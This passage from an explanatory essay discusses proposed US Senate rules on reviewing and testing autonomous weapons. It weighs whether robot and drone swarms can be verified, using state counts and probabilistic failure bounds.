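Draft legislation that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would write the review process into law and add criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. Manual control is harder to arrange for a swarm than for a single drone, because one person cannot steer a hundred drones by hand. The draft would also make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that the weapons work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request that year proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds.

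The same draft would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Investigators could learn a good deal about causes from this record, but they couldn't work out failure rates unless it also included the number of successes.

### Whether anyone can verify a swarm

Some critics doubt that more testing would be enough. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the collective behaviour of swarms "cannot be validated and verified", so using them may violate international law. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful.

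In *The Question of Swarms Control*, Verbruggen (2019) argues that engineers can check that each robot meets its specification but cannot verify the group from the robots' programs alone. Mathematical models of the whole group often fail in practice because robots act at slightly different times, make random choices and lack a view of the whole. Verbruggen still considers verification "not fundamentally impossible" and thinks researchers may solve the problem.

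The number of possible situations is one obstacle. If each of ten robots can be in any of six states, such as searching, carrying or waiting, the group has about 60 million combinations. For identical robots, it may be enough to count how many are in each state, which reduces the total to 3,003, a number a computer can easily check. But these counts ignore where the robots are, so they suit questions about waiting times better than questions about collisions.

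Engineers such as Abeywickrama and colleagues respond by verifying limited claims with a probability attached. One example is the requirement that every robot outside the delivery area must move at least once every 100 seconds. In a simple model where a waiting robot has a 5% chance of setting off each second, the probability that it is still waiting after 100 seconds is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A developer can calculate this without running any trials.

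The result depends heavily on the 5% figure. If crowding lowers it to 2%, the probability of an overlong wait rises to 13%, so the developer has to measure the figure in crowds as well as in open space. Even at 0.6% per wait, if a hundred robots each wait once, independently, there is a 45% chance that at least one of them waits too long. The developer can therefore support a requirement such as "fewer than 1% of waits shall exceed 100 seconds", but not an absolute one such as "every robot shall move".

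The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of safety claim. SPIE's *Swarm Engineering*, a news article from a professional society for optics, is right that there is no reliable way to guarantee the behaviour of a whole swarm by directing individual drones. A bounded claim gives only a limit on how often a particular failure happens in stated conditions, and users of many other machines accept evidence of that kind.

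The critics' case is stronger for weapons than for cloakrooms. A cloakroom operator can keep the floor dry, limit the number of robots and close the room when conditions go outside the tested range. In a war, an opponent will look for conditions the testers did not try, and the failure-rate bound no longer holds when someone chooses conditions to cause failures. Testers can bring in a skilled team to play the opponent, but the resulting bound would apply only to opponents who behave like that team.
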